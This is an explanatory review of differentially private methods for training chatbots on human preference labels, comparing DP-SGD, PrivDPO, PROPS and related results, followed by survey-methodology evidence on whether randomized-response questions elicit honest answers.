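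Coverage now concerns the starting model, which writes the answers that people compare. It must have a reasonable chance of producing the answers that the ideal chatbot would give, because people can't judge answers they never see. The lower bound also gets worse as coverage gets worse, so this requirement isn't just a result of how the proof was done. The algorithm handles poor coverage by lowering its reward estimates for answers whose rewards are uncertain. Flips increase that uncertainty by a factor of 2.2 at ε = 1, so the trained chatbot will tend to stay closer to the starting model.

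A developer could also collect labels in rounds, with people comparing new answers from the chatbot as it improves. The paper gives a guarantee for this setting that does not depend on the starting model's coverage, but the algorithm would take too much computation to run in practice.

### When central privacy is almost free

In the central model, the noise can become negligible as data accumulates. Chen and Tan studied the simplified problem of finding the best answer to each prompt when the lists of prompts and answers are fixed. Their algorithm calculates how often each answer beats another, adds random noise to these win rates, and combines the noisy rates into reward estimates. The next table applies their noise formula to one pair of evenly matched answers, at ε = 0.5 and with a one-in-100,000 chance that the guarantee fails.

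| Labels on the pair | Sampling error in the win rate | Noise added for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

Without privacy, the expected loss from choosing a wrong answer falls exponentially as labels accumulate. Chen and Tan prove that above a threshold amount of data, the private algorithm has the same order of exponential decay, and they describe privacy as coming "for free" in that sense. That threshold depends on how close the best answers are to the alternatives, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Chat data also has far fewer labels per pair of answers than the example in the table. Often there is only one, and the algorithm then has to rely on the features to pool information across pairs.

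Cho and Sun reach a similar conclusion for a guarantee that covers the whole record. With linear rewards and good coverage, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

The first term is the error from limited data, and the second is the error added by privacy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second divided by the first is 1/(nε²), so with 10,000 records the privacy term is about 1% of the first even at ε = 0.1. Cho and Sun also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate once n exceeds roughly d/ε, which is 20,000 records for 2,000 features and ε = 0.1. They leave open whether a better method exists for smaller datasets.

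In both results, the noise does little harm, but it protects the data only from people who see the finished model, because the developer must hold every true label or record.

### Many labels from one person

The guarantees so far cover only one label or one record. When one person gives many labels, the ε values add up (the basic composition rule), so if Dana gives 200 labels at ε = 1 each, the total is 200, which is practically no protection. Hiring more raters doesn't make this worse, because each person's total includes only their own labels.

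A company could instead fix Dana's total ε at 1 and divide it among her 200 labels. Each label then gets ε = 0.005 and stays unflipped with probability 50.1%. By the rule for effective samples, 800 raters giving 200 labels each would supply as much information as a single unflipped label.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the allowance is divided this way and each of n people gives m labels, the error bound for the reward weights grows with √m, even though more labels ought to reduce the error. Picking one of Dana's 200 labels at random and flipping it at ε = 1 would give her the same total protection as dividing the allowance, and would yield about 170 times as much information. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) also includes this option, but notes that it wastes most of the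 data.

Tighter accounting helps somewhat. Basic composition prepares for the worst case, in which all 200 reported labels happen to be true and every one of them moves the observer towards Dana's real opinion. At ε = 1, the chance of that is less than one in 10^27. If the guarantee may fail with a small probability δ, the accounting can leave out such unlikely outcomes. A standard formula bounds the total for k labels by

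ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 labels at ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, this gives the earlier example's total of about 5.8. For 200 labels at ε = 1, it gives 411, which is worse than the 200 from simple addition. Exact calculation with the flip probabilities lowers the total to about 142, which is still useless. Cho and Sun mention two other frameworks, Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy, that also track accumulated privacy loss more closely, but no accounting method can go below the exact figure for the same δ.

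If all 200 of Dana's labels followed from her view on abortion, an observer who took the majority of the flipped labels would be wrong about that view less than once in a billion times. Better privacy accounting can't prevent this inference, because the information is in the data.

Exact accounting is more useful when each label has a very small ε. With the same δ, a total ε of 1 allows each of the 200 labels an ε of about 0.019 instead of 0.005. Each label then stays true with probability 50.5%, and about 56 raters, instead of 800, supply as much information as one label collected without noise. Keeping only one label per person at ε = 1 still provides about 12 times as much information per rater. A company that wants local protection should therefore recruit many people and ask each very few sensitive questions.

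Dana's device could also combine all her labels into a single noisy report. According to *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, for many statistical problems this makes n people with m samples each nearly as informative as nm people with one sample each. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that, for ε below 1, the error in estimating the shares of several categories falls with √m. These results are for the case where everyone's samples come from the same distribution, which isn't true of opinions on abortion. Dana's two-hundredth label mostly repeats what her first few revealed about her and adds little about anyone else.

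Zhang and colleagues propose a method for the central model in which extra labels do help. At each training step, it averages the updates suggested by each person's labels, removes people whose averages lie far from the rest, and adds noise to what remains. The error bound falls with √m and with n. In their experiments on sentiment and summarization, the method also did better than other ways of protecting all of a person's labels together. Jiang and colleagues leave that kind of protection to future work for their private version of DPO. But Zhang and colleagues' method lets the collector see the true labels, and the theory assumes that all raters share one set of reward weights. If they don't, the method may remove people with unusual views as outliers.

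## Training experiments with privatised preference labels

Most of the mathematical bounds assume linear rewards, an assumption that may not hold for a chatbot with billions of parameters. Training real models on protected labels measures more directly how much the protection reduces quality. In the experiments so far, the loss has depended at least as much on where the noise is added as on ε. A method that adds noise to every parameter learned little at ε = 16, while one that adds noise only where the label has an effect came close to ordinary training at ε = 1.

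### Noise in every direction

In ordinary training, the developer takes a batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the model's parameters. That suggested change is the example's gradient, and the model moves by the average of the batch. DP-SGD adds two steps. The developer first shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit C, which is called clipping:

clipped g = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

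Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The developer then adds random noise, scaled to C, to each parameter's update.

Clipping limits how far any one example can move the model, whatever it contains, and the added noise masks a change of that size in any direction. The guarantee therefore covers the prompt, both answers and the label together, which is more protection than Dana needs if the company wrote the question.

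Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) presented an early private version of RLHF in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They used DP-SGD in all three stages of training: fine-tuning on example answers, fitting the reward model, and PPO. Teku and colleagues explain that Wu's team split the data into three separate sets, one for each stage. No record enters more than one stage, so the ε values don't have to be summed, but each stage has less data to learn from. PPO also complicated the privacy accounting because the chatbot keeps writing new answers during training. According to Cho and Sun, Wu's team modified PPO to make the accounting manageable. This line of work mostly used models with millions of parameters, such as GPT-2.

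Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a larger model, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with DPO on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies that Anthropic collected to make its models more helpful and less harmful. Their main measure was reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which training had favoured the answer people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. DPO reached about 64% without privacy and 55% with DP-SGD at ε = 16. That ε allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of almost nine million, so the model learned little even with a very weak privacy guarantee. Training also took six times as long with DP-SGD, because it clips each example's gradient separately.

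The size of the model explains much of this. With a clipping limit of C = 1, Jiang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 to each parameter. Over three billion parameters, that gives a noise vector of length about 20,000, while the sum of the 64 clipped gradients in a batch has length at most 64. Larger batches would have improved this ratio, but they kept the batch size and learning rate of ordinary DPO, so 55% is probably not the best that DP-SGD can do. They also tried clipping limits from 0.1 to 100, without clear improvement.

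### Noise along one line

PrivDPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose instead, relies on their finding that Dana's choice moves the model along a single line, which the prompt and the two answers fix. Let ψ be the probability that the model in training currently gives to B being the better answer. Counting movement towards A as positive, and leaving out the constant β, DPO takes these steps along the line:

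if Dana chose A: ψ

if Dana chose B: ψ − 1

The more strongly the model already favours A, the smaller the step for a choice of A. The two steps always differ by exactly 1, so the noise has to hide only a difference of 1 along one known line. If Dana chose A, PrivDPO replaces the true step with one of two values:

ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

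If she chose B, the same two values occur with the probabilities swapped, so the step is differentially private with strength ε.

At the start of training, ψ is 0.5, so the true step when an annotator chooses A is 0.5 towards A. At ε = 1, PrivDPO takes a step of 1.08 towards A with probability 73% and an equal step towards B with probability 27%, so the average step is still 0.5 towards A. Each step is more than twice the true size to make up for the steps in the wrong direction. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise.

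The developer can multiply each example's loss by a suitable random weight instead of handling gradients separately. This has the same effect, so PrivDPO takes about as long as ordinary DPO.

Developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred answers before DPO, which would reveal the labels before any noise was added. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune on both answers equally, so this stage uses no preferences but the model still learns the style of the data.

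### Results on Anthropic-HH

Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with randomized response uncorrected for the flips, and with Duchi's mechanism and the Piecewise mechanism, two general-purpose methods for adding unbiased noise to a number. These two methods allow for any true step between −1 and 1, so they add more noise than is needed when only two steps are possible. The table gives reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B.

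| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise mechanism | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Duchi's mechanism | 56.9% | 59.5% |
| Randomized response, uncorrected | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| DPO without privacy | 64.8% | 64.8% |

PrivDPO kept about nine-tenths of non-private DPO's improvement over guessing at ε = 1, and just under two-thirds at ε = 0.5. Its lead over uncorrected randomized response at ε = 0.5 is only 0.8 points, which could be chance, because most of these figures come from a single training run and the few repeats varied by about one point. But PrivDPO was also ahead at both values of ε on the two other models of similar size that Jiang and colleagues tested, Pythia-2.8B and Llama3.2-3B.

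At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's reward accuracy rose with model size, from 59.4% with three billion parameters to 63.2% with seven billion and about 65% with 14 and 32 billion. Noise along one line doesn't grow with the number of parameters the way DP-SGD's noise does. But Jiang and colleagues give no reward accuracy for the larger models without privacy, so the figures don't show how much privacy reduced their accuracy.

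GPT-4.1 also compared the trained models' answers. At ε = 0.5 on Anthropic-HH, it preferred PrivDPO's answer to ordinary DPO's 48.7% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, 42.7% for Llama3.2-3B and 40.2% for Pythia-2.8B. It preferred PrivDPO's answer to that of uncorrected randomized response 69.6%, 63.5% and 57.7% of the time, respectively.

The theoretical rule for effective samples implies that the 161,000 labels in Anthropic-HH are worth about 34,000 unflipped labels at ε = 1 and 9,700 at ε = 0.5. These experiments are consistent with the idea that a large dataset can compensate for a lot of label noise. Jiang and colleagues did not test the rule itself, which would require training the same model on 34,000 unflipped labels and comparing the results.

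Jiang and colleagues tested whether people's choices can be inferred from the finished model. Their attacker already has the prompt and both answers, and guesses that people preferred the answer the model scores higher. Some guesses will be right because the model has learned what people generally like, so they measured how much more accurate the guesses were on training pairs than on new pairs, then subtracted the same difference for a model trained on no preferences. The resulting advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points for ordinary DPO on three datasets, and below one point for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. This is more direct evidence about labels than membership inference gives, though a more sophisticated attack might find more leakage.

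### The same update from a flipped label

Randomized response biases DPO, but a few lines of algebra show that simple processing of the flipped labels can remove the bias. Jiang and colleagues say that such processing can't remove it, and they present PrivDPO as an alternative to randomized response.

Suppose randomized response keeps each label with probability p, and write loss(A) and loss(B) for the ordinary DPO losses when the label is A or B. If the recorded label is A, the debiased loss is

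[p × loss(A) − (1 − p) × loss(B)] / (2p − 1)

and if it is B, A and B swap places. Apart from the division by 2p − 1, which restores the loss to its normal size, this is the correction that Chowdhury and colleagues use for reward models. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) apply it to DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*, which deals with labels that are wrong at a known rate.

The training steps combine in the same way as the losses. For a recorded A, the step along the line is

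[p × ψ − (1 − p) × (ψ − 1)] / (2p − 1) = ψ + (1 − p)/(2p − 1)

and for a recorded B it is

[p × (ψ − 1) − (1 − p) × ψ] / (2p − 1) = ψ − p/(2p − 1)

With p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), (1 − p)/(2p − 1) equals 1/(e^ε − 1), and p/(2p − 1) equals 1 + 1/(e^ε − 1). These are PrivDPO's two values, and they occur with the same probabilities. PrivDPO is therefore randomized response followed by a debiased DPO loss. Jiang and colleagues neither cite nor test robust DPO, so their comparison with randomized response measures how much the debiasing helps.

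In Jiang and colleagues' threat model, the trainer holds the true labels, and the adversary sees the trained model and its intermediate versions. But the debiased loss needs only the recorded label and the flip rate, so Dana's browser could apply the random flip before sending her label, and the company could run the same training without learning what she chose. For a single pass through the data, the updates would have the same probability distribution as PrivDPO's, so 63.6% is also an estimate of what Qwen2.5-3B would achieve under local differential privacy at ε = 1. A company that runs PrivDPO on true labels therefore adds as much noise as it would under local differential privacy, but doesn't protect Dana's label from its own staff.

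Flipping labels on the device has another advantage if the developer trains for several passes. PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses an example, so two passes at ε = 1 add up to ε = 2. A label that Dana's browser has flipped once can be reused any number of times without further loss of privacy.

The algebra also helps explain Jiang and colleagues' results for the reward margin, the average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. On Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 1, the margin was 0.316 for PrivDPO and 0.109 for uncorrected randomized response, a much wider difference than in reward accuracy. Uncorrected flips make people's preferences look closer to even than they are. Where opinion is fairly balanced, this multiplies the gap that best fits the labels by about 2p − 1, which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.24 at ε = 0.5. Across the three small models, the uncorrected margins were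 0.34 to 0.40 times PrivDPO's at ε = 1 and 0.24 to 0.26 times at ε = 0.5, so this shrinkage could account for most of the difference in margins. Lowering β, which lets the chatbot move further from the starting model for the same gap in scores, might recover part of the difference without any debiasing, but Jiang and colleagues kept β fixed.

### Using a half-trained model to correct labels

Teku and colleagues designed PROPS to reduce the harm from flips when ε is very small. The method applies random flipping once to each label and splits the data in half. The developer trains a first model on one half with DPO and uses it to predict the label of every pair in the other half. PROPS then combines the two imperfect labels for each of those pairs, the privatised human label and the model's prediction, and continues training on the result. The predictions cause no further privacy loss because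 the first model was trained only on privatised labels.

To combine the two labels, the developer needs to know how often the model is wrong, and can work this out without seeing any true labels. Let f be the flip rate and g the model's error rate. If the two kinds of error are independent, the labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement rate = g(1 − f) + f(1 − g)

The developer can count the disagreements and knows f, so

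g = (disagreement rate − f) / (1 − 2f)

At ε = 0.5, for example, f is 37.8%, so a disagreement rate of 47.5% would imply that the model is wrong about 40% of the time.

PROPS then chooses the label most likely to be true given both sources. Teku and colleagues prove that, with only two sources, this always means following the more reliable one. If the model makes fewer errors than the flips introduce, training on the second half uses the model's guesses, and uses the human labels only to estimate the error rate. Otherwise, it uses the flipped labels, as plain randomized response would.

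Teku and colleagues checked the estimated error rates against the true labels. The next table sets their figures beside the flip rates.

| ε | Flip rate | Model's estimated error rate | Model's true error rate | More reliable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 42.1% | 41.3% | Model's guess |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 46.8% | 40.2% | Flipped human label |
| 1 | 26.9% | 41.5% | 36.6% | Flipped human label |
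| 2 | 11.9% | 33.4% | 36.2% | Flipped human label |
| 5 | 0.7% | 27.7% | 26.8% | Flipped human label |

On these figures, the model's guesses help only at ε = 0.1. But Teku and colleagues report their largest gains over randomized response at higher values of ε. They trained Pythia-1B and two versions of GPT-2 and had GPT-4 compare the answers. For GPT-2 Medium on prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for chatbots, PROPS won or tied 55.4% of comparisons at ε = 0.1, 86.2% at ε = 0.5 and 84.4% at ε = 1. Unless the first model was much more accurate in that experiment than in the table, the gains at 0.5 and 1 must come from something other than better labels, perhaps training in two stages.

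The other results are mixed. On truthy-dpo, a dataset about truthful answers, PROPS won or tied 72.2% of comparisons for GPT-2 Medium at ε = 0.1 but 46.4% at ε = 1. These scores include ties, so a method that is only as good as its rival can score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 55%. Each test used about 100 prompts, and training used at most 2,000 preference pairs, so a developer with a much larger dataset can't infer much from the exact figures.

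PROPS also won or tied 81.0% of comparisons with DP-SGD for GPT-2 Medium on truthy-dpo at ε = 0.1, although its lead mostly disappeared at ε = 1. But DP-SGD protected the whole record in these tests and made only one pass through the data, while each stage of PROPS made three or four.

PROPS could also make the labels less representative. A model trained on everyone's labels will tend to guess the majority's choice, so replacing human labels with its guesses would misrepresent raters with minority views most often. The error-rate calculation treats mistakes as random, so it would not reveal if they fell mainly on one group.

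### Protecting everything one person contributed

PrivDPO and PROPS protect one label at a time, while Zhang and colleagues' AUP-RLHF protects all of a person's labels together. At every step, AUP-RLHF first checks whether most people's average gradients are close together, and stops training if they aren't. It then counts how many people in the batch have averages near each person's. Someone near at least two-thirds of the batch stays in, someone near fewer than half is dropped, and anyone in between stays with a probability that rises with the count. Because the remaining averages are close together, replacing one person changes the result only slightly, so less noise is needed to hide the change.

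The noise affects only the last layer of the reward model. PPO then trains the chatbot with the finished reward model. Zhang and colleagues used two chatbots, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, and two tasks, writing positive film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. For the summaries, they set up the data as 1,800 people with 50 labels each.

On the summaries, AUP-RLHF gave useful results only with a weak privacy guarantee. GPT-4 preferred the private Gemma model's summaries to those of the model before RLHF 39% of the time at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. At ε = 3, the company would have done better to skip RLHF. At ε = 8, an observer's odds can change by a factor of about 3,000, although that limit covers all 50 of a person's labels together.

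One of the methods it beat, randomized response with ε divided equally among each person's labels, is a weak baseline. At ε = 3, the 90,000 labels carry about as much information as 80 unflipped ones. Keeping only one label per person would have given the equivalent of about 1,500 unflipped labels, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

The noise measurements support collecting fewer labels per person, from more people. At ε = 1, the noise on the summarization data rose from 0.37 with five labels per person to 2.43 with 50. The total number of labels was fixed, so more labels per person meant fewer people, which made each person's contribution harder to hide, although in theory extra labels from the same people help. With 50 labels per person, AUP-RLHF added slightly more noise at ε = 1 than a simpler version of DP-SGD that clips each person's average, but much less at ε = 3 and ε =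 8.

### Adding the noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun also avoid adding noise directly to the chatbot, but they protect the whole record of prompt, answers and label. They use DP-SGD to train only the final layer of the reward model, which combines an answer's fixed features into a reward. With Gemma-2B, this layer has about 2,000 weights, so DP-SGD adds noise to thousands of numbers instead of billions. The norm of the features can also be capped, which limits the size of the gradients before any clipping. DPO's gradients have no such limit, so clipping is more likely to distort them.

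When a user asks a question, an existing chatbot writes N answers and the private reward model picks the one with the highest score. The developer doesn't train the chatbot on the feedback. This uses no more of the privacy budget ε, because the reward model is already private, but every reply requires N answers, and the chatbot must be able to produce a good one. In one example, a user asked for a businessman's phone number. The selected answer was an invented number with two or four candidates, and a refusal with eight or more.

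Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and tested on 8,000. They compared their method with DPO trained by DP-SGD, and with a two-stage version of RLHF that trains a private reward model on half the data and a private chatbot on the other half. For both comparison methods, they trained only a small set of weights added to the chatbot. Each figure below is the share of test pairs in which the method gave the preferred answer the higher score, averaged over three runs.

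| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Two-stage private RLHF | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The comparison favours Cho and Sun's method, which scores answers with a model built to rank them. The other two methods use the total probability the chatbot gives to an answer, which tends to be lower for long answers whatever their quality. The comparison also doesn't directly measure the replies users would receive. Taken on its own, the last row shows that accuracy rose by less than one point as ε went from 0.5 to 2, so noise was probably not what limited it. Cho and Sun suggest that the fixed features did.

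They also ran simulations with known true rewards to measure how good the resulting choices were. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, 1,000 records and ε = 1, their method closed about 57% of the gap between the starting model and the best achievable one. Two-stage private RLHF ended slightly worse than the starting model, and DPO with DP-SGD much worse. With a moderate penalty, DPO with DP-SGD did about as well as their method, and with a weak penalty and only 100 records it did better. Keeping the noise away from the chatbot is therefore most useful when the starting model is already good and the developer wants only small changes.

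### What the training data leaves out

All of these experiments added noise to existing datasets. The raters had not been promised privacy when they gave their labels, so they had no reason to answer differently. The experiments can therefore measure how much the noise harms a given set of labels, but not whether a promise of privacy would have produced more honest ones.

The datasets also contain little sensitive feedback. Many of the prompts asked for summaries of Reddit posts or for film reviews. An AI model labelled UltraFeedback, one of Jiang and colleagues' datasets, so those labels don't reveal any person's opinions. Anthropic-HH comes closest. Cho and Sun note that its prompts may touch on health, legal or financial matters, but neither they nor Jiang and colleagues report separate results for such prompts. Noise may do more harm on these prompts, because any one contested subject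 usually has fewer labels than the dataset as a whole.

The scoring method in these studies could even give a model a lower score for learning from honest labels. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer answer A to the abortion question, but caution lowers the recorded share to 48%. A model trained on candid labels would learn to favour A, and so would agree with only 48% of held-out labels from unprotected raters. A model that had learned to favour the other answer would agree with 52%. To detect a gain in honesty, researchers would need other evidence of what the raters really think.

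## Survey studies of whether protected questions get honest answers

For about half a century, survey researchers have compared protected and direct questions on subjects such as drug use, tax evasion and abortion, and some have checked the answers against other evidence. Protected questions sometimes get answers that people would otherwise hide, but part of the apparent gain in honesty comes from people who misunderstood the instructions or answered at random.

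### How the questions work

Warner's original design also works for opinions. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which a hidden throw of a die selects either "I am for capital punishment" or "I am against capital punishment", and the respondent says only "true" or "not true". In a later version, called forced response, a random draw determines whether each person should answer truthfully or give a set answer such as "yes".

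The crosswise model, which dates from 2008, needs no coin or die. In *Pouring water into wine*, Walzenbach and Hinz (2019) asked people in the German town of Konstanz whether they had given blood in the past twelve months, and paired this with a question about their father's birthday. People said only whether their two answers were the same or different. The researcher doesn't know the father's birthday, but can estimate the share of donors from the probability that a birthday falls in a given part of the year. The mathematics is the same as for Warner's design. In the most common version, a quarter of people are expected to answer "yes" to the harmless question, which gives the same protection as randomized response at an ε of about 1.1.

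The item count technique, also called the list experiment, hides an answer inside a total. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) used it to ask Mississippi voters about a referendum on an anti-abortion measure. One group heard a list of four activities, such as discussing politics with family and paying union dues, and said how many they had done. Another group heard the same list plus "voted 'YES'" on the measure. The average count was 1.54 in the first group and 2.11 in the second, which implies that about 56% voted yes. The protection is incomplete, because anyone in the second group who answered "zero" revealed that they had not voted yes. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) call the technique by far the most popular sensitive-question format among political scientists.

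### When researchers assume that more is better

Most studies of these methods have no record of respondents' true answers. Researchers ask one group directly and another with protection, and treat the method that produces more admissions as more accurate. Survey researchers call this the "more is better" assumption, and they reverse it for behaviour that people like to exaggerate.

Much of the medical evidence is of this kind. *Measuring Induced Abortion in Mexico* (Lara, Strickler and colleagues, 2004) compared face-to-face interviews, a computer with recorded questions, a questionnaire that women filled in themselves, and randomized response. The table shows the share of women who reported an attempted abortion under the two methods with the highest rates.

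| Women surveyed | Randomized response | Self-completed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, Mexico City | 21.7% | 19.3% |
| Rural women, Chiapas | 36.1% | 10.1% |
| Household survey, Mexico City | 17.9% | 10.8% |

Lara and colleagues concluded that randomized response was the most promising of the four methods. But among the hospital patients, the ordinary questionnaire came within 2.4 points of it, so most of the benefit there may have come from answering without an interviewer. In Chiapas, randomized response produced more than three times as many reports. Rural women may have had more reason to hide an abortion, but they may also have had more trouble with the instructions, and comparing rates can't separate these explanations.

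In such comparisons, the protected methods usually do better by this standard. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined 32 studies and found that randomized response did better on 168 of 226 questions, and that its advantage was larger on more sensitive subjects. About two-thirds of the research they reviewed used convenience samples, such as psychology students.

Two more recent meta-analyses compare the crosswise model with direct questions. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2021) found that the crosswise model did better on 84 of 89 items. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) examined 141 items and found an average difference of 4.88 percentage points between the two methods.

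These results show that protected questions change people's answers, but this change indicates greater honesty only if every additional admission is true.

### Comparing answers with the truth

A stronger test is to survey people whose true answers researchers already know, for example from court or welfare records. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found only six such studies from the first 35 years of randomized response. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response, compared with 49% under other methods.

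That advantage is less certain than it looks. The 49% matches the simple average of the figures for four other methods, including 62% wrong answers for self-completion on a computer, which was tested in only one study. Face-to-face interviews had 42% wrong answers, only four points more than randomized response, and both figures have standard errors of about ten points. Five of the six studies compared randomized response with another method, and it did worse in two of those five. In one of the two, 28% of answers were wrong under randomized response and 16% in face-to-face interviews.

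The six studies also share a design flaw. Everyone in the samples had the trait in question, so the researchers could count false denials but not false admissions. If a confused respondent gave a random answer that happened to be an admission, the researchers counted it as a success.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, designed an experiment that could detect both kinds of error. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and offered them a $2 bonus for winning a dice game. In the first version, players privately predicted a roll, clicked to roll a digital die, and reported whether they had been right. Nobody could identify individual cheaters, but only one prediction in six should have been correct, so they calculated that about 25% of players had cheated. In the second version, players won by rolling a six.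 The website recorded the rolls, so each cheater could be identified, and about 5% cheated.

The survey then asked players whether they had reported their result honestly. It randomly assigned each player to one of four methods: a direct question, forced response, the crosswise model, or the unrelated-question method, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one.

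In the prediction game, only 10% of cheaters admitted it when asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated-question method reached 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The crosswise model reached 28%, but it also counted 10.7% of honest players as cheaters. Its estimate of the overall cheating rate, 15%, was closer to the true 25% than any other method's. However, because three-quarters of the players were honest, about eight points of that estimate came from honest players counted as cheaters and only about seven from actual cheaters.

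In the second game, direct questioning estimated the cheating rate correctly, and about 70% of cheaters confessed. The crosswise model overestimated the rate by about eight percentage points because it counted 11.9% of honest players as cheaters. A smaller share of cheaters confessed under all three protected methods than under direct questioning. There were so few cheaters that these differences could be due to chance, but Höglinger and Jann plausibly suggest that players who knew the website had recorded their roll might feel obliged to confess when asked directly, whereas randomization let them lie without being caught.

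They conclude that no protected method outperformed direct questioning, but the crosswise model may still have made some people more honest. Random answers split evenly between "same" and "different", which the model's formula treats as a cheating rate of 50%. So if a fifth of people answer at random, about 10% of honest players will appear to be cheaters. If random answering caused all the false positives in the prediction game, and cheaters answered at random as often as honest players, about 22% of the cheaters who followed the instructions admitted to cheating. That is about twice the rate for direct questions, although most cheaters still denied it.

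### Why careless answers can look honest

Random answers pull the crosswise estimate towards 50%. When few people have done something and fewer admit it, more honest answers also raise the estimate, so a higher estimate could have either cause. Walzenbach and Hinz avoided this problem by asking about blood donation, which is rare but which people like to claim. If protection makes people more honest about it, the estimate should fall, whereas random answers would raise it.

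The crosswise model raised the estimate of blood donation instead of lowering it. In the direct group, 11.1% said they had given blood in the past year, while the crosswise estimate was 18.1%. Red Cross figures put the true rate at about 4% or less. Walzenbach and Hinz calculate that random answers from 18% of respondents would explain the gap between the two methods, and random answers from 30% would explain the gap between the crosswise estimate and the Red Cross figure. They had 1,340 usable answers from a general population sample and found no group of respondents in which the crosswise model reduced exaggeration. The crosswise estimate was 22% online and 4% on paper, but few people used the paper form and they may have differed in other ways.

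Other researchers have asked about things that almost nobody has experienced. *Evaluating Sensitive Question Techniques* describes a German survey that asked 1,685 people whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model produced clearly incorrect estimates for both. *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021) reports crosswise estimates of up to 15% where the true value was zero, and attributes the errors to people who rushed through the questionnaire and to problems with the harmless questions. The average estimate from the item count technique did not differ significantly from zero.

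The next table compares the effects of honesty and random answering on a crosswise estimate with what researchers found.

| What the question asks about | Effect of more honesty | Effect of random answers | Crosswise result compared with direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something rare that people hide, such as shoplifting | Up | Up | Higher |
| Something rare that people claim, such as giving blood | Down | Up | Higher |
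| Something almost nobody has had, such as Chagas disease | None | Up | Well above the true rate |
| Something about half of people admit | Up, if others still hide it | None | About the same |

The last row comes from the meta-analysis by Sagoe and colleagues, which found that the crosswise model's advantage grew with the sensitivity of the question. They measured sensitivity by how far the estimate from direct questioning was from 50%. Random answers would produce the same pattern, because they move an estimate most when it starts far from 50%. Sensitivity could produce it too, since behaviour that half of people openly admit may not embarrass anyone, but the pattern is weak evidence for honesty if random answering predicts it equally well.

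Carelessness could also account for the average difference that Schnell and Thomas found. If 10% of people admit something when asked directly, random answers from only 12% of respondents would raise the crosswise estimate by 4.8 points. Combining more studies doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023) argue that careless answering affects nearly all crosswise studies, including those in the meta-analyses, and has led to unjustifiably positive conclusions.

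Schnell and Thomas found larger gaps between protected and direct answers in highly educated groups such as students, and in Konstanz less educated people answered much the same under both methods. If confusing instructions caused the gap, we would expect it to be largest among less educated people. Some of the gap among students may therefore come from more honest answers, or from students rushing rather than misunderstanding. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch varied how much explanation people received. According to Sagoe and colleagues, detailed instructions reduced false positives among highly educated people, which suggests that they too had misunderstood the shorter version.

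### The Mississippi referendum

The best evidence for randomized response comes from a study of voting on abortion. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Most commentators expected it to pass easily. In a telephone poll taken the day before the vote, only 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6% voted against it. The poll had no similar error on the rest of the ballot, so many voters had apparently hidden their opposition.

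Rosenfeld and colleagues telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in that election. They chose 19 counties where opposition to the amendment had been unexpectedly high given the vote for the Republican candidate for governor, because concealment was likely to be worst there. In those counties, 65.3% of voters had voted against the amendment. The next table shows the average error in the estimated opposition for each county, after weighting for who responded.

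| Method | Average error | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.6 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 14.9 points too low | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 points too high | Under 1% |
| Randomized response | 4.0 points too high | 13% |

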